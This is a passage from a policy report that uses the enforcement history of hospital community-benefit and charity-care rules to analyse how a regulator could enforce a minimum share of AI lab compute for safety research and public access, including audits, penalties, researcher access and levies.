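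An auditor therefore can't leave this part of the work to AI yet, though an AI classifier may be good enough to sort jobs by type. Human reviewers would do better, but they would disagree on almost a quarter of the choices. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would reach the experts' answer about 87 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers in a small field tend to share opinions about what is promising, and many work for the labs or hope to.

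Having three reviewers assess each of the 30 sampled projects in every fortnightly report would require 90 assessments per lab each time, too many for the few people qualified to do them. A yearly sample of 30 projects from each of five labs would require 450 assessments, which is manageable. The regulator should publish these reviews but not require labs to reach a pass mark. A lab could easily challenge a penalty for poor research if the experts often disagreed, but it would find a penalty for a false compute report much harder to dispute.

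## Enforcing the obligation

An auditor's finding that a lab has missed its minimum matters only if a regulator acts on it. For a nonprofit hospital that does too little for its community, the main penalty is the loss of its tax exemption. IRS officials told GAO in 2020 that the IRS had not revoked any hospital's exemption for that reason in the previous ten years.

### How a hospital could report nothing and pass

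An IRS agent does each three-yearly review by reading the hospital's tax return, looking at public sources such as its website and Medicare data, and answering a list of questions. The agent doesn't contact the hospital and can't ask how much care it provided. From 2015 to 2019, agents completed more than 4,700 of these reviews and referred almost 1,000 hospitals for audit.

The IRS could not tell GAO whether any of those referrals concerned community benefit. Its case system had seven codes for problems with the Section 501(r) duties but none for the community benefit standard. Officials thought an agent worried about community benefit would probably have used a general code, such as "operational requirements". But from 2016 to 2019, agents referred fewer than ten cases a year for anything outside Section 501(r), so fewer than 40 referrals in those four years could have been about community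 benefit.

GAO then gave the IRS a list of 37 hospital organisations whose 2016 returns showed zero or negative spending on community benefit. (The number falls to 30 after a correction for negative Medicaid figures.) Agents had referred 21 of the 37 for further checks, all because of possible problems with their financial assistance policies or needs assessments. They had not referred the other 16, because those hospitals met the Section 501(r) requirements. A hospital could therefore report spending nothing on community benefit and still avoid referral if it met those requirements. Yet IRS officials agreed that little or no spending could indicate noncompliance.

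The agents' instructions were part of the problem. Agents had to say whether they could verify each factor of the community benefit standard, but the instructions didn't specify how many unverified factors justified an audit. The IRS also ran automated checks on nonprofits' tax returns, but none covered Schedule H. GAO suggested a simple query to flag hospitals that reported spending below a set percentage. IRS officials replied that they didn't need one because agents already reviewed every hospital.

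### Why the IRS enforced the specific duties

The IRS did much more to enforce the Section 501(r) duties. From 2015 to 2018 it sent hospitals more than 300 written advisories and charged 40 of them an excise tax, a penalty collected as a tax. Over roughly the same period, more hospitals reported that they were complying. A hospital now owes $50,000 if it fails to assess its community's health needs in any three-year period, according to *Description of H.R. 9504* (2026), by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

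| Duty under Section 501(r) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess community health needs every three years | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Maintain a financial assistance policy | 16% | 33% | 62% |
| Limit charges to patients who qualify for help | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Limit billing and debt collection | 56% | 70% | 77% |

Enforcement probably explains only part of the rise. Many hospitals would have been rewriting their policies anyway, because the final regulations applied to tax years beginning after 29 December 2015, according to *The State of Charity Care in the United States*, a note in the Texas Law Review. The percentages are also based on the hospitals' own answers to yes-or-no questions. The IRS did not penalise every failure. In 2016, 10 percent of hospitals, or roughly 250 organisations, did not report a needs assessment. Some were probably too new to owe one, but the number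 is still far larger than 40.

Still, the contrast with community benefit is large, for practical reasons. If a hospital hasn't published a policy, the IRS agent has a code for the problem, and the IRS can ask the hospital to fix it. But the law sets no amount of community benefit, so to take away a hospital's exemption for providing too little, the IRS would have to defend its own judgement, perhaps in court.

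Whether a penalty works also depends on the cost of complying. A modest penalty and an official letter may be enough to get a hospital to write a policy or commission an assessment, since either costs far less than an extra year of free care for hundreds of patients. But a $50,000 tax would not persuade a hospital to give away another $5 million of treatment.

Specific duties can fail too, because a hospital can meet them on paper without giving patients the help they need. In 2019 KFF Health News, a health journalism service cited by TIGTA, reported that 45 percent of nonprofit hospitals routinely billed patients whose incomes were low enough to qualify for help. It estimated that hospitals had sent $2.7 billion in bills to people who would probably have qualified if they had applied.

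The IRS has rarely revoked a hospital's tax-exempt status, its strongest penalty, even for breaches of the specific duties. The Texas Law Review note counts fewer than five revocations under Section 501(r), all of them involving government hospitals. These hospitals can keep their income free of federal tax under a different section of the code, so they lost little. EY's *IRS revokes tax-exempt status of government hospital organization* (2025) describes a case published in May 2025. The hospital had no plan for meeting local health needs, and the assessment it gave the IRS covered several organisations but did not name the hospital. It had asked the IRS to end its charitable status when the audit began, and EY presumes it wanted to escape the Section 501(r) rules.

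Private hospitals can easily avoid that outcome. Under the regulations, the IRS excuses a failure if the hospital corrects and discloses it, unless the failure was wilful or egregious. The note argues that this gives the IRS too much discretion. But the rule also encourages hospitals to admit mistakes, and a regulator would want labs to do the same.

### What happened when the IRS asked fewer questions

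In April 2022 the IRS decided to limit its reviews to the community benefit standard, which it treated as the only review the Affordable Care Act required. It cut the questionnaire from 207 questions to 17, dropping those on needs assessments and on income from unrelated businesses. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that referrals for audit fell by 98 percent between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years.

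Hospitals can't have improved that much in two years. Most of the questions that used to lead to referrals had been dropped, and the questions about community benefit led to hardly any. This supports GAO's earlier finding that reviewers had no usable test for the vaguer duty to provide community benefit.

The IRS had some grounds for the change. Audits that began with a desk review often ended with no change, including more than half of the 22 completed in the 2023 fiscal year and six of the nine completed in 2024. Compliance checks, a lighter inquiry that the IRS uses for problems with financial assistance policies, more often led to corrections. The hospital agreed to correct something in 78 percent of the 64 checks completed in 2023 and 85 percent of the 75 completed in 2024. The shorter questionnaire also cut the average review from 7.5 hours to 3.8, which gave agents more time for other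 cases.

But these numbers are very small for an industry of this size. Reviewing the 2,645 hospitals on the IRS's list at 3.8 hours each takes about 10,000 hours over three years, roughly the work of two full-time employees. EY estimated for the hospitals that the federal exemption is worth $13.2 billion a year.

TIGTA found that the IRS's review list omitted 142 hospitals it should have included. Staff missed 73 of them because they searched for a code on each organisation's account instead of checking who filed Schedule H. Another 56 were new hospitals that the IRS would have added if it had updated the list every year. Staff lost 11 when copying data between databases, and the IRS had classified the other two as private foundations.

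The IRS also deliberately left 14 government hospitals out of its reviews, reasoning that reviewing them would waste resources because their income would stay untaxed whatever the reviewers found. That makes sense for an agency that collects taxes, but Congress had ordered the reviews to find out whether hospitals were serving the public. An agency that measures its success by revenue would be poorly suited to enforcing a safety mandate.

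To make up for the shorter reviews, the IRS used its data to pick 45 hospital organisations for audit. By November 2024 it had started 36 of these audits and finished none. According to the Texas Law Review note, the IRS announced 35 audits that year, apparently aimed at hospitals with low reported community benefit. The two sets of audits probably overlap. If so, the IRS can use the spending figures to choose targets, as GAO had recommended. It still has no legal minimum to hold those hospitals to, and the note warns that staff cuts at the agency could delay the audits or end them early.

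### Challenges from states and school districts

Hospitals have faced more serious challenges to their property tax exemptions, which states and local governments control. Provena Covenant Medical Center, a Catholic hospital in Urbana, Illinois, lost an exemption worth $1.1 million (Hinshaw, *Illinois Supreme Court Denies Property Tax Exemption for Provena Covenant*, 2010). The state's revenue department had ended the exemption in 2003 after learning that the hospital's charity care was less than 1 percent of its revenue (Baldas, *Illinois hospital loses tax-exempt status for not being charitable enough*, 2010).

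Neither the legislature nor the courts had said how much charity was enough. The department made its own test, comparing the cost of the hospital's charity with its revenue and with the value of the exemption, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the decision in March 2010 in *Provena Covenant Medical Center v. Department of Revenue*, but only three of the seven justices supported the main opinion, while two dissented in part and two did not take part. The opinion therefore did not directly bind other hospitals, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Denial of Property Tax Exemption for Illinois Hospital Affirmed* (2010).

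Illinois had shown that a government could enforce a vague standard, though it took seven years to do so in a case over one hospital's 2002 taxes. In 2012 the legislature replaced that standard with an exact minimum, which most hospitals already met. New Jersey also set an exact requirement after a tax court found that some hospitals did not meet the conditions for exemption. Under a 2021 law described in the Lown Institute's *Hospital Community Benefit Policy Watch* (2024), hospitals there pay local governments $3 per bed per day unless they spend more than 12 percent of their operating budget on community benefit. A 300-bed hospital that owes the fee pays $328,500 a year, less than a third of what Provena's exemption was worth.

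In both states, a court defeat for hospitals led to a clearer rule that was fairly cheap to meet. If a vague safety duty produced one very large penalty, labs would likewise have a strong reason to ask Congress for a precise minimum close to what they already spend.

In Pennsylvania, a hospital that is nonprofit under federal rules must still apply for a property tax exemption and, if challenged, prove that it deserves one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It must pass a five-part test that the state's Supreme Court created in 1985. The Pottstown School District used this test to challenge the exemption of its local hospital, one of several owned by the nonprofit chain Tower Health. In 2023 an appeals judge found that Tower Health ran the hospital for profit, and upheld rulings against three of its other hospitals, according to Spotlight PA's *A Pa. hospital's revoked property tax exemption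 is a 'warning shot'*. The Lown Institute attributes the loss of tax exemption to excessive executive pay and management fees.

Two of the hospitals, which had the same owner, got opposite results on appeal under the same test. In December 2023 the state Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal over Phoenixville Hospital, one of the other three, so it lost its exemption, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. Supreme Court won't hear Tower Health's appeal* (2023). In May 2025 the same court ruled for Pottstown Hospital, finding that it had no profit motive and had provided substantial uncompensated care, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Finds Taxpayer Hospital Qualifies as Public Charity* (2025).

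School districts and cities sue hospitals because they receive the tax if they win, which gives them a motive that an IRS agent doesn't have. Few outsiders would gain in the same way from a lab's safety spending. Congress could create a similar motive by paying whistleblowers part of the penalty, as the False Claims Act does for people who expose fraud against the federal government. Lab staff who know which experiments their managers have relabelled as safety research would be more useful informants than any school district.

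The burden of proof also matters. Pennsylvania hospitals have to prove that they qualify, and in Illinois the lack of information about Provena's parent company counted against it. Poor records would hurt a lab that had to prove it had met its minimum, but they would protect the lab if the regulator had to prove a violation.

Finally, the technology can become outdated before a lawsuit ends. Provena's case lasted seven years, and Pottstown waited more than two years for a court to reverse the ruling against it. A lab that could postpone payment until its last appeal might release several generations of models in the meantime. The law could require the lab to pay first and entitle it to a refund with interest if it won.

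### What Congress is considering for hospitals

The main federal development of 2026 concerns disclosure. On 1 July the House Ways and Means Committee voted 25 to 15 in favour of H.R. 9504, the Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). The vote followed party lines, and it was unclear whether the bill would become law that year, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Lawmakers Move Forward on Overhaul of Tax Exempt Hospital Reporting Obligations* (2026).

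The bill would make hospitals report how many applications for financial assistance they received, granted and denied, which would help reviewers see whether hospitals apply their assistance policies. Organisations with more than 100 beds or more than $100 million in patient revenue would generally have to report by facility, which the IRS declined to require in 2021. Small rural hospitals with special Medicare status would be exempt from reporting by facility. GAO would also have to estimate how much income tax the 25 hospital organisations with the highest revenue would owe if they were taxable.

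The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the committee that the bill was better than an earlier draft but still didn't strike the right balance. It welcomed the removal of a calculation that would have treated hospitals as for-profit taxpayers.

H.R. 9504 would not set a minimum and, according to the Joint Committee's description, would not add a penalty for giving too little. It would also take effect slowly. The health department would have two years to publish a standard list of hospital services, and the largest hospitals would start reporting in tax years that begin more than a year after that. If the bill passed at the end of 2026 and the department took the full two years, these hospitals would first report for 2030.

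The other pending bill, H.R. 3019, would give the IRS a minimum to enforce, equal to the value of each hospital's tax exemptions. But it would add this minimum to Section 501(r), where the penalty for failure can be the loss of charitable status. A hospital that had exemptions worth $12 million and spent $11.9 million would risk losing the full $12 million over a $100,000 shortfall. The IRS would probably excuse a hospital like that, and might hesitate to punish one that was several million dollars short, as it has hesitated to revoke exemptions in the past. If hospitals instead had to pay the missing amount plus a surcharge, the penalty would grow with the shortfall.

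### The cost of missing a compute floor

For a lab, the nearest equivalent to losing a tax exemption would be an order to stop operating. A regulator would be even more reluctant to issue one than the IRS is to revoke an exemption, because millions of customers would lose a service they use every day.

The fines in existing AI laws are far too small to enforce a spending duty. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on compute and must use 20 percent of it, or $4 billion, for safety research. If it uses only 5 percent, or $1 billion, its compute bill stays the same, but it has an extra $3 billion of chip time to train its next model or serve paying customers.

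New York's RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, which cost a lab comparatively little to follow. If the same fine applied to the missing safety compute, $1 million would be one three-thousandth of the $3 billion the lab kept, and less than it spends on compute in half an hour. Even if the regulator treated every day as a new violation and fined the lab $1 million each time, the total would be $365 million a year, about 12 percent of the $3 billion.

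The chance of being caught also matters. If a lab expects the regulator to notice only half the time, having to pay back $3 billion costs it $1.5 billion on average, so it still profits from cheating. The lab breaks even when the chance of being caught equals the amount it kept divided by the amount it would have to pay.

| Penalty if the regulator proves the shortfall | The lab pays | Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is |
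|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $1 million | Any, even 100% |
| The shortfall | $3 billion | Below 100% |
| The shortfall plus 25% | $3.75 billion | Below 80% |
| The shortfall plus 100% | $6 billion | Below 50% |
| The shortfall plus 300% | $12 billion | Below 25% |

The table leaves out the advantage of having the chips early. A lab in a close race might be willing to pay $3.75 billion next year for an extra $3 billion of capability research now. The delay also makes the safety work less valuable, because in Gan's model early research lowers all later risk.

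Growth makes late payment easier still. If the lab's compute bill tripled to $60 billion the following year, the missing $3 billion would fall from 15 percent of a year's compute to 5 percent. The law could instead require the lab to make up the missing share, 15 percent of the larger bill, or $9 billion. That might be more than its safety teams could use well in addition to their normal 20 percent. Checking compliance every quarter would be better. The lab could then fall behind by at most about $750 million before the regulator acted, and it would have to catch up while that was still a significant share of its compute.

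The lab should generally make up the shortfall in safety research, because a cash payment to the Treasury would not replace the missing work. Maryland similarly requires hospitals to refund patients they charged between 2017 and 2021 who could have had free care. A hospital that fails to do so can be fined up to $50,000 per violation, according to the Lown Institute.

### False reports and honest mistakes

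A lab that misses its minimum can admit it or hide it, so the penalty for hiding it has to be larger. Suppose a lab that reports its own $3 billion shortfall must make up the money plus 25 percent, a total of $3.75 billion. If the regulator would discover a concealed shortfall half the time, a lab caught hiding one would have to owe more than $7.5 billion in total for reporting to cost less on average. A surcharge of 200 percent, which brings the total to $9 billion, would be enough.

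Such a large penalty should apply only when the facts are clear, such as when a lab conceals something by leaving a rented data centre out of its report or relabelling jobs after its managers set a target. Counting an interpretability project that the regulator would have excluded is a debatable judgement. Heavy penalties for such judgements would lead labs to avoid borderline projects, some of which could help make their next models safer. The Section 501(r) rule for hospitals sensibly excuses failures that the hospital discloses and corrects, unless they are wilful or egregious.

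The penalties could therefore increase with the seriousness of the failure:

| What the lab did | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Classified a project wrongly, then disclosed and corrected it | A corrected report and no fine |
| Reported a shortfall itself | Makes up the missing compute plus 25% |
| Missed the minimum for several quarters in a row | Also starts no new large training run until it has caught up |
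| Knowingly concealed a shortfall | Makes up the missing compute plus 200%, and the executives who signed the report face personal liability |

The percentages are illustrative, because the right ones depend on how often auditors catch concealment, and nobody will know that until auditors have some experience. The ban on new training runs is the strongest penalty for a lab that has not lied, because it removes the competitive advantage that makes late payment attractive. Existing models would keep running, so a regulator could impose the ban without cutting off customers.

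The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the board that inspects company auditors, is a precedent for holding executives personally liable. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. Requiring lab executives to certify compute reports under the same threat would give them a reason to report accurately even if their lab were rich enough to ignore a fine.

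None of these penalties would work well against shortfalls smaller than the error in an audit. If the error were 6 percentage points of all compute, as Dean and Larsen's estimate may imply, a lab with a 20 percent floor could keep $1.2 billion of chips for other work without the regulator being able to prove a violation. It would help to make the lab prove that it had met the minimum despite the possible error. The lab would then have to report 26 percent, or $5.2 billion. This would be expensive for an honest lab, but better records could reduce the cost. With an error of 2 points, the lab would have to report only 22 percent.

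### Paying for the regulator

Enforcement requires only a small staff who can check the reports and defend their findings in court. A fee of 0.1 percent of the compute bill would raise $20 million a year from the lab in the example, enough for about 65 specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads. The fee would equal 0.5 percent of the $4 billion the lab owes in safety research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, already gets most of its budget from fees its licensees pay.

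The law should set the fee, so that labs can't bargain over it and the regulator doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. It should also state how often the regulator must inspect each lab and what an inspection must cover. The Affordable Care Act required only a review of each hospital's community benefit activities every three years, and the IRS could cut that review to 17 questions without asking Congress.

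## Public access as part of the obligation

The duty of public access that some proposals add to a safety minimum could take several forms, and they help different people.

A lab can let the public use its models free or at low cost. Students, small charities and people who can't afford a subscription gain most. This does little to make AI safer, although wide use shows people what current models can do.

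A lab can also give independent safety researchers access to its models and chips. This directly benefits far fewer people, but it probably does the most for safety, because researchers whom the lab doesn't employ can check its claims and investigate problems it would rather not study.

A lab can instead contribute chips or money to a public computing facility, where a government or university decides who gets computing time. Scientists in every field benefit, so the value for safety depends on how much of that time goes to safety projects.

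If a law gave equal credit for all of these, a lab would probably choose free public use, since most labs already offer a free chatbot. Even a narrower duty can fail, because people who qualify for help often don't receive it, as has happened for years at American hospitals.

### Charity care that patients never receive

Each nonprofit hospital chooses who qualifies under its financial assistance policy. On Schedule H of their tax returns, hospitals estimate how much of their bad debt came from patients who would probably have qualified. In 2019 KFF Health News' *Patients Eligible For Charity Care Instead Get Big Bills* added up those estimates from the latest returns of 2,508 nonprofit organisations. It found that 1,134 of them (45 percent) routinely billed such patients. These organisations had given up collecting $2.7 billion of those bills, a tenth of all the bad debt that nonprofit hospitals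 reported.

The $2.7 billion figure is rough. Nobody audits the hospitals' estimates, and the debts are valued at what the hospitals expected to be paid, which is generally more than the care cost. The figure also leaves out bills that poor patients struggled to pay, and some hospitals may have reported too little. The owner of St. Joseph Medical Center in Tacoma, Washington, told the IRS in several filings that none of its bad debt came from billing poor patients. Washington's attorney general then sued, alleging that the hospital's staff had orders never to offer a charity care application unprompted, and to request a deposit at least three times before giving one to a patient who asked. The owner settled for more than $22 million in refunds and debt forgiveness without admitting wrongdoing.

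Dollar For, a nonprofit that helps patients apply for charity care, estimates that hospitals fail to give eligible patients $14 billion or more in help each year, about five times the hospitals' own estimate. It based this estimate partly on a Maryland study that matched patients' bills to their incomes. Dollar For campaigns on the issue, but nobody has a much better number. According to KFF's *Hospital Charity Care*, it is unclear what share of eligible patients get any help.

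In Dollar For's survey of more than 1,600 patients, 52 percent said the hospital had given them no information about charity care. Only 29 percent of respondents with bills they couldn't afford had learned about charity care, applied and received it.

The application forms discourage other patients. One small Minnesota hospital asks applicants 53 questions about their finances, including the model of their car and the value of their livestock, according to KFF Health News' *As ranks of uninsured grow, charity care can be hard to come by* (2026). More than two thirds of the state's hospitals ask about assets such as retirement accounts, property and vehicles. Paying a bill usually takes only a few clicks on the hospital's website.

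The rules also differ between hospitals. Some Minnesota hospitals give free care to households earning up to $47,000, while others stop at about $15,000. A cancer patient who earned $41,000 told reporters that her local hospital system had turned her down for earning too much. She would have found a more generous policy thirty miles away, but she didn't know to look for one.

### Setting thresholds and screening patients

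Oregon has tried two remedies. Its income limits for free and discounted care took effect in January 2020. Since July 2024, hospitals have also had to screen most patients for eligibility and apply any discount before sending the first bill.

The income levels seem to have had little effect. Charity care rose from $276.9 million in 2019 to $279.1 million in 2020, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Hospital Community Benefit Data Brief*. But 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and Oregon hospitals had already increased their charity care while legislators debated the rules. Screening had a clearer effect. Charity care rose by 30 percent in 2024, from $230.9 million to $299.3 million, although the screening requirement covered only half the year. But charity care still made up only 1.5 percent of hospitals' operating expenses, down from 2.0 percent in 2019.

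Data from the first full year of screening show where much of the increase came from. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Acute Care Hospitals Annual Financial Trends 2025* reports these amounts at list charges, so they are larger than the costs above.

| At list charges | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity care | $753.7 million | $917.4 million | +$163.7 million |
| Bad debt | $259.0 million | $188.2 million | −$70.8 million |
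| Both together | $1,012.7 million | $1,105.6 million | +$92.9 million |

The fall in bad debt offset more than two fifths of the rise in charity care. Hospitals had been billing some patients who were never going to pay, and screening reclassified those bills as charity care. This matters a great deal to a patient who no longer hears from a debt collector, but it costs the hospital much less than the rise in charity care suggests. A regulator that counted only that rise would overstate what hospitals had given up.

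Hospitals complained that the screening was inaccurate. Most use software that guesses a patient's income from credit records or neighbourhood, because they can't see tax returns. In the Oregon Health Authority's *Hospital Feedback on the First Quarter Implementation of HB 3320* (2025), most estimated that the software was right about 85 percent of the time. Some large hospital systems sent their own executives letters offering financial help. Yet before the law took effect, hospitals had assured the state that these tools were accurate. Hospitals had been using the tools to decide which unpaid bills to send to collectors, and patients with unpaid bills were more likely to be poor than the general public.

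In 2026 the legislature loosened part of the rule. Hospitals now have to screen insured patients only if they owe more than $1,500 for a visit, up from $500, according to The Lund Report's *In Oregon, Democrats weaken protections against hospital bills* (2026). Uninsured patients and those on Medicaid still get automatic screening.

Colorado's experience shows that hospitals can neglect screening too. Since September 2022 they have had to screen all uninsured patients, and any insured patient who asks. Patients with incomes up to 2.5 times the poverty level pay limited rates, and 67,863 people received help in the year to June 2025, an increase of 5.75 percent. The Colorado Hospital Association (2026) says hospitals screened more than 300,000 patients that year. But the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Hospital Discounted Care Data Reporting* (2026) has no screening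 information for 114,274 of the 303,580 patients in the hospitals' data. Some of those people did not belong in the data, but the department could not explain the missing information for about 58,000, most of them uninsured. A consumer group's 2024 investigation found that 42 percent of the state's hospitals were breaking the law, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 in 5 Colorado hospitals fail to comply with patient rights law*.

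North Carolina instead offered hospitals higher Medicaid payments if they cancelled old debts, discounted bills by at least half for patients earning up to three times the poverty level, and enrolled eligible patients automatically. The program eliminated $6.5 billion in medical debt (Fierce Healthcare, *N.C. eliminates $6.5B in medical debt with hospital incentive program*), though the hospitals had already judged much of that debt uncollectible.

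Refunding patients afterwards is harder. When Maryland ordered refunds for patients who had paid for care that should have been free, tax privacy laws stopped hospitals from checking whose income had been low enough to qualify. Under the state's plan, as The Baltimore Banner described it, government agencies would identify the patients and write to them, and each patient would have to agree to share their information before getting a refund.

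### What labs offer researchers

Labs' offers to outside researchers are small, and the labs mostly set the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes in which researchers apply for free credits to use their models. In 2024 OpenAI also offered up to $1 million in credits through a federal programme for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, according to FedScoop. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model through the same programme. In 2026 OpenAI is spending about $1 million on compute every ten minutes, though the company was much smaller when it made the offer.

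Credits also limit the kind of research people can do, because they pay only for sending questions to a finished model and reading the answers. A researcher can use them to test whether a model gives dangerous advice, but not to check a model before its release. Interpretability work usually requires access to the model's internals, which credits don't provide. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI hacking incident, has had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's, according to the AI Futures Project. Few other groups have similar access.

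A lab that chooses its own researchers has a conflict of interest, as a hospital does when it writes its own test of who is poor. It can favour friendly projects or leave awkward applications unanswered, and still publish a generous policy. The hospital rules suggest some terms for a legal duty:

- The regulator sets the criteria, and anyone with a current federal research grant for AI safety qualifies automatically.
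- An independent panel chooses among applicants when there isn't enough compute for everyone.
- The lab must answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and give reasons for refusing.
- Researchers can publish their results without the lab's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.
- The lab reports how many people applied, how many it accepted, and how much compute they used.

The last item would reveal a programme that is offered but barely used. If a lab set aside 10 million chip-hours and researchers used 200,000, the regulator could ask whether the application process or a lack of suitable projects was the cause. The lab should get credit only for the hours used, valued at cost, and should keep records of refused applications so that mistakes are easier to correct than they were in Maryland.

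### Public computing facilities

The main American facility is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computing, data and models from government and private partners. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. It has since helped about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

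Companies voluntarily provide much of what researchers use. Nvidia pledged $30 million, mostly in computing time, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. Divided evenly among 900 teams, the two pledges come to about $56,000 per team, while a safety researcher at the hypothetical large lab has about $6 million of compute a year.

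In September 2026 NSF made the pilot permanent by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award covers running and coordinating the network but not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR will therefore still depend on others for its chips. A contribution from labs would fill that gap, and NSF already has a system for choosing projects without the companies' involvement.

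NAIRR also supports research in fields such as medicine, fusion and materials. If a lab gave NAIRR 10 million chip-hours and safety projects used a tenth of them, only 1 million should count towards a safety minimum. The lab could instead reserve its gift for safety research, as OpenAI did with its $1 million in credits.

California's CalCompute is at a much earlier stage. SB 53 calls for a state-owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and train users. A 14-member consortium must first give the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027, covering cost, funding sources and rules for use. But the state can't form the consortium until legislators appropriate money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. In August 2026 the state's list of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed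 no plan. A legislator who wanted labs to contribute to CalCompute would have to wait until it exists or let the labs give to NAIRR in the meantime.

### When a free service is a public benefit

A free chatbot is the hardest kind of access to judge, because it helps millions of people and is also good marketing. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year on free service for 200 million people. If 4 percent of them buy subscriptions that each earn the lab $140 a year after costs, the lab makes $1.12 billion. Advertising brings in another $500 million, and training on the conversations saves $400 million in data costs, so the service pays for itself. Yet the lab could still report the full $2 billion as a public contribution. If access counted towards the large lab's $8.75 billion safety floor, the chatbot would cover more than a fifth of it.

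In practice nobody could measure those gains accurately. A lab can't know which subscribers would have paid anyway, and the value of conversations as training data is a guess. Clear conditions would work better than subtracting estimates. Access should count as a public benefit only if:

- the lab doesn't train on the users' data or show them advertising;
- the offer adds to what the lab provided before the law;
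- users qualify by need or public purpose, under published rules;
- the offer is not a trial that leads to a paid plan;
- users get the same models and reliability as paying customers.

| Offer | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot open to everyone | No | The lab already provides it to win customers |
| Three free months for students | No | It is a trial |
| Blanket discount for universities | Only if the price is below cost | Otherwise the lab still makes a profit |
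| New free accounts for public libraries, with no training on the data | Yes, as public access | The lab gives up compute and gets little back |
| Reserved chips for independent safety researchers | Yes, as safety research | An outside panel chooses the projects |

Labs don't need a mandate to provide a popular service they already offer, such as a free chatbot. Some companies would object that the chatbot does more good than a few thousand library accounts, and they may well be right. Hospitals make a similar case for their emergency rooms, which everyone values and which also bring in paying patients.

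The proposed minimum of 70 percent of compute for outside customers is meant to keep chips away from capability research, so it doesn't matter whether those customers pay. A free chatbot could reasonably count towards that minimum but earn no credit as a public benefit. A lab like Anthropic, whose paying customers account for only about a quarter of its compute spending, would need far more outside demand, probably by cutting prices or expanding its free service.

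A lab could also get customers to generate useful data and then train its next model on that data. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to train on customers' data or buy data that outside companies have generated with AI.

### Access and misuse

Any of these arrangements could also help people who want to cause harm. A free account costs an attacker nothing, and someone the lab has banned can open another. Wider access gives foreign companies more chances to copy a model by training on its answers.

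Access for safety researchers is harder to arrange, because their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. To find out whether a model would help someone break into a power grid, a researcher has to ask it for that help. The research stops if the lab's filters block the request or its staff close the account. But if the lab removes the filters for anyone who claims to be a researcher, attackers will make the same claim to avoid them.

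Oregon's automatic screening would be a poor way to decide who gets access to unfiltered or unreleased models. When the software wrongly approves a patient, the hospital loses the payment for a bill, but a wrong approval here would give an impostor an unfiltered model. If 1,000 people applied, 10 of them were impostors, and the check caught 85 percent of impostors, one or two would still get in. Automatic approval makes sense for credits to use the ordinary public model. For unfiltered or unreleased models, the lab or the independent panel should check each person, and researchers could work on the lab's own systems, where staff can monitor what they do. The extra checks should have a deadline, so that labs can't easily use security as an excuse to turn critics away.

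A minimum for outside customers creates a different risk. A lab that had to use 70 percent of its chips for customers would find the target harder to meet each time it turned away a suspicious customer. Managers might loosen the lab's misuse filters or keep accounts that they would otherwise close. The law could reduce that pressure by counting the compute used by those filters toward the minimum, and by lowering the minimum temporarily if a lab had to withdraw a dangerous model.

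## Alternatives to in-house spending: a levy, a tax credit or a safety standard

Under a spending floor, each lab keeps the money and chooses the projects, so its managers can avoid awkward research questions. A regulator also has to judge which work was really safety research. Lawmakers could instead tax the labs and give the money to an independent fund, offer a tax credit for safety spending, or set a safety standard and let each lab decide how much to spend on meeting it.

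### A levy that pays into an independent fund

A frontier lab's work can harm people who neither own the company nor buy from it, and economists usually recommend a tax when a cost falls on outsiders. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a country should pay to reduce the risk from AI. He assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. Standard American estimates value a life at about $10 million, roughly 120 times what a person consumes in a year. Removing half the risk would therefore be worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60 percent of a year's GDP.

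The answer also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones assumes that the danger lies ten years ahead and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Multiplying that half by the ten years and the 60 percent gives 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. In this case the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. The average over 10 million simulations with other assumptions is 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount is zero. If a year's GDP could remove only a tenth of the removable risk, for example, the result would be 0.6, and the country should spend the money on something else.

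These figures cover spending by the whole economy on every way of reducing the danger, so they don't give a rate for a levy on labs. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research, but leaves the question open.

A tax on all AI chips would also charge universities and companies that never train a frontier model. It could change how labs behave, though not always for the better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between developers and finds that a higher price for compute improves safety when they respond by cutting performance more than safety, which happens only under some conditions.

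Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens instead, collected when a company sells the use of its models. They want it mainly to protect government revenue as AI replaces workers. A token tax would work badly as a safety levy, because a lab would owe nothing for training its next model.

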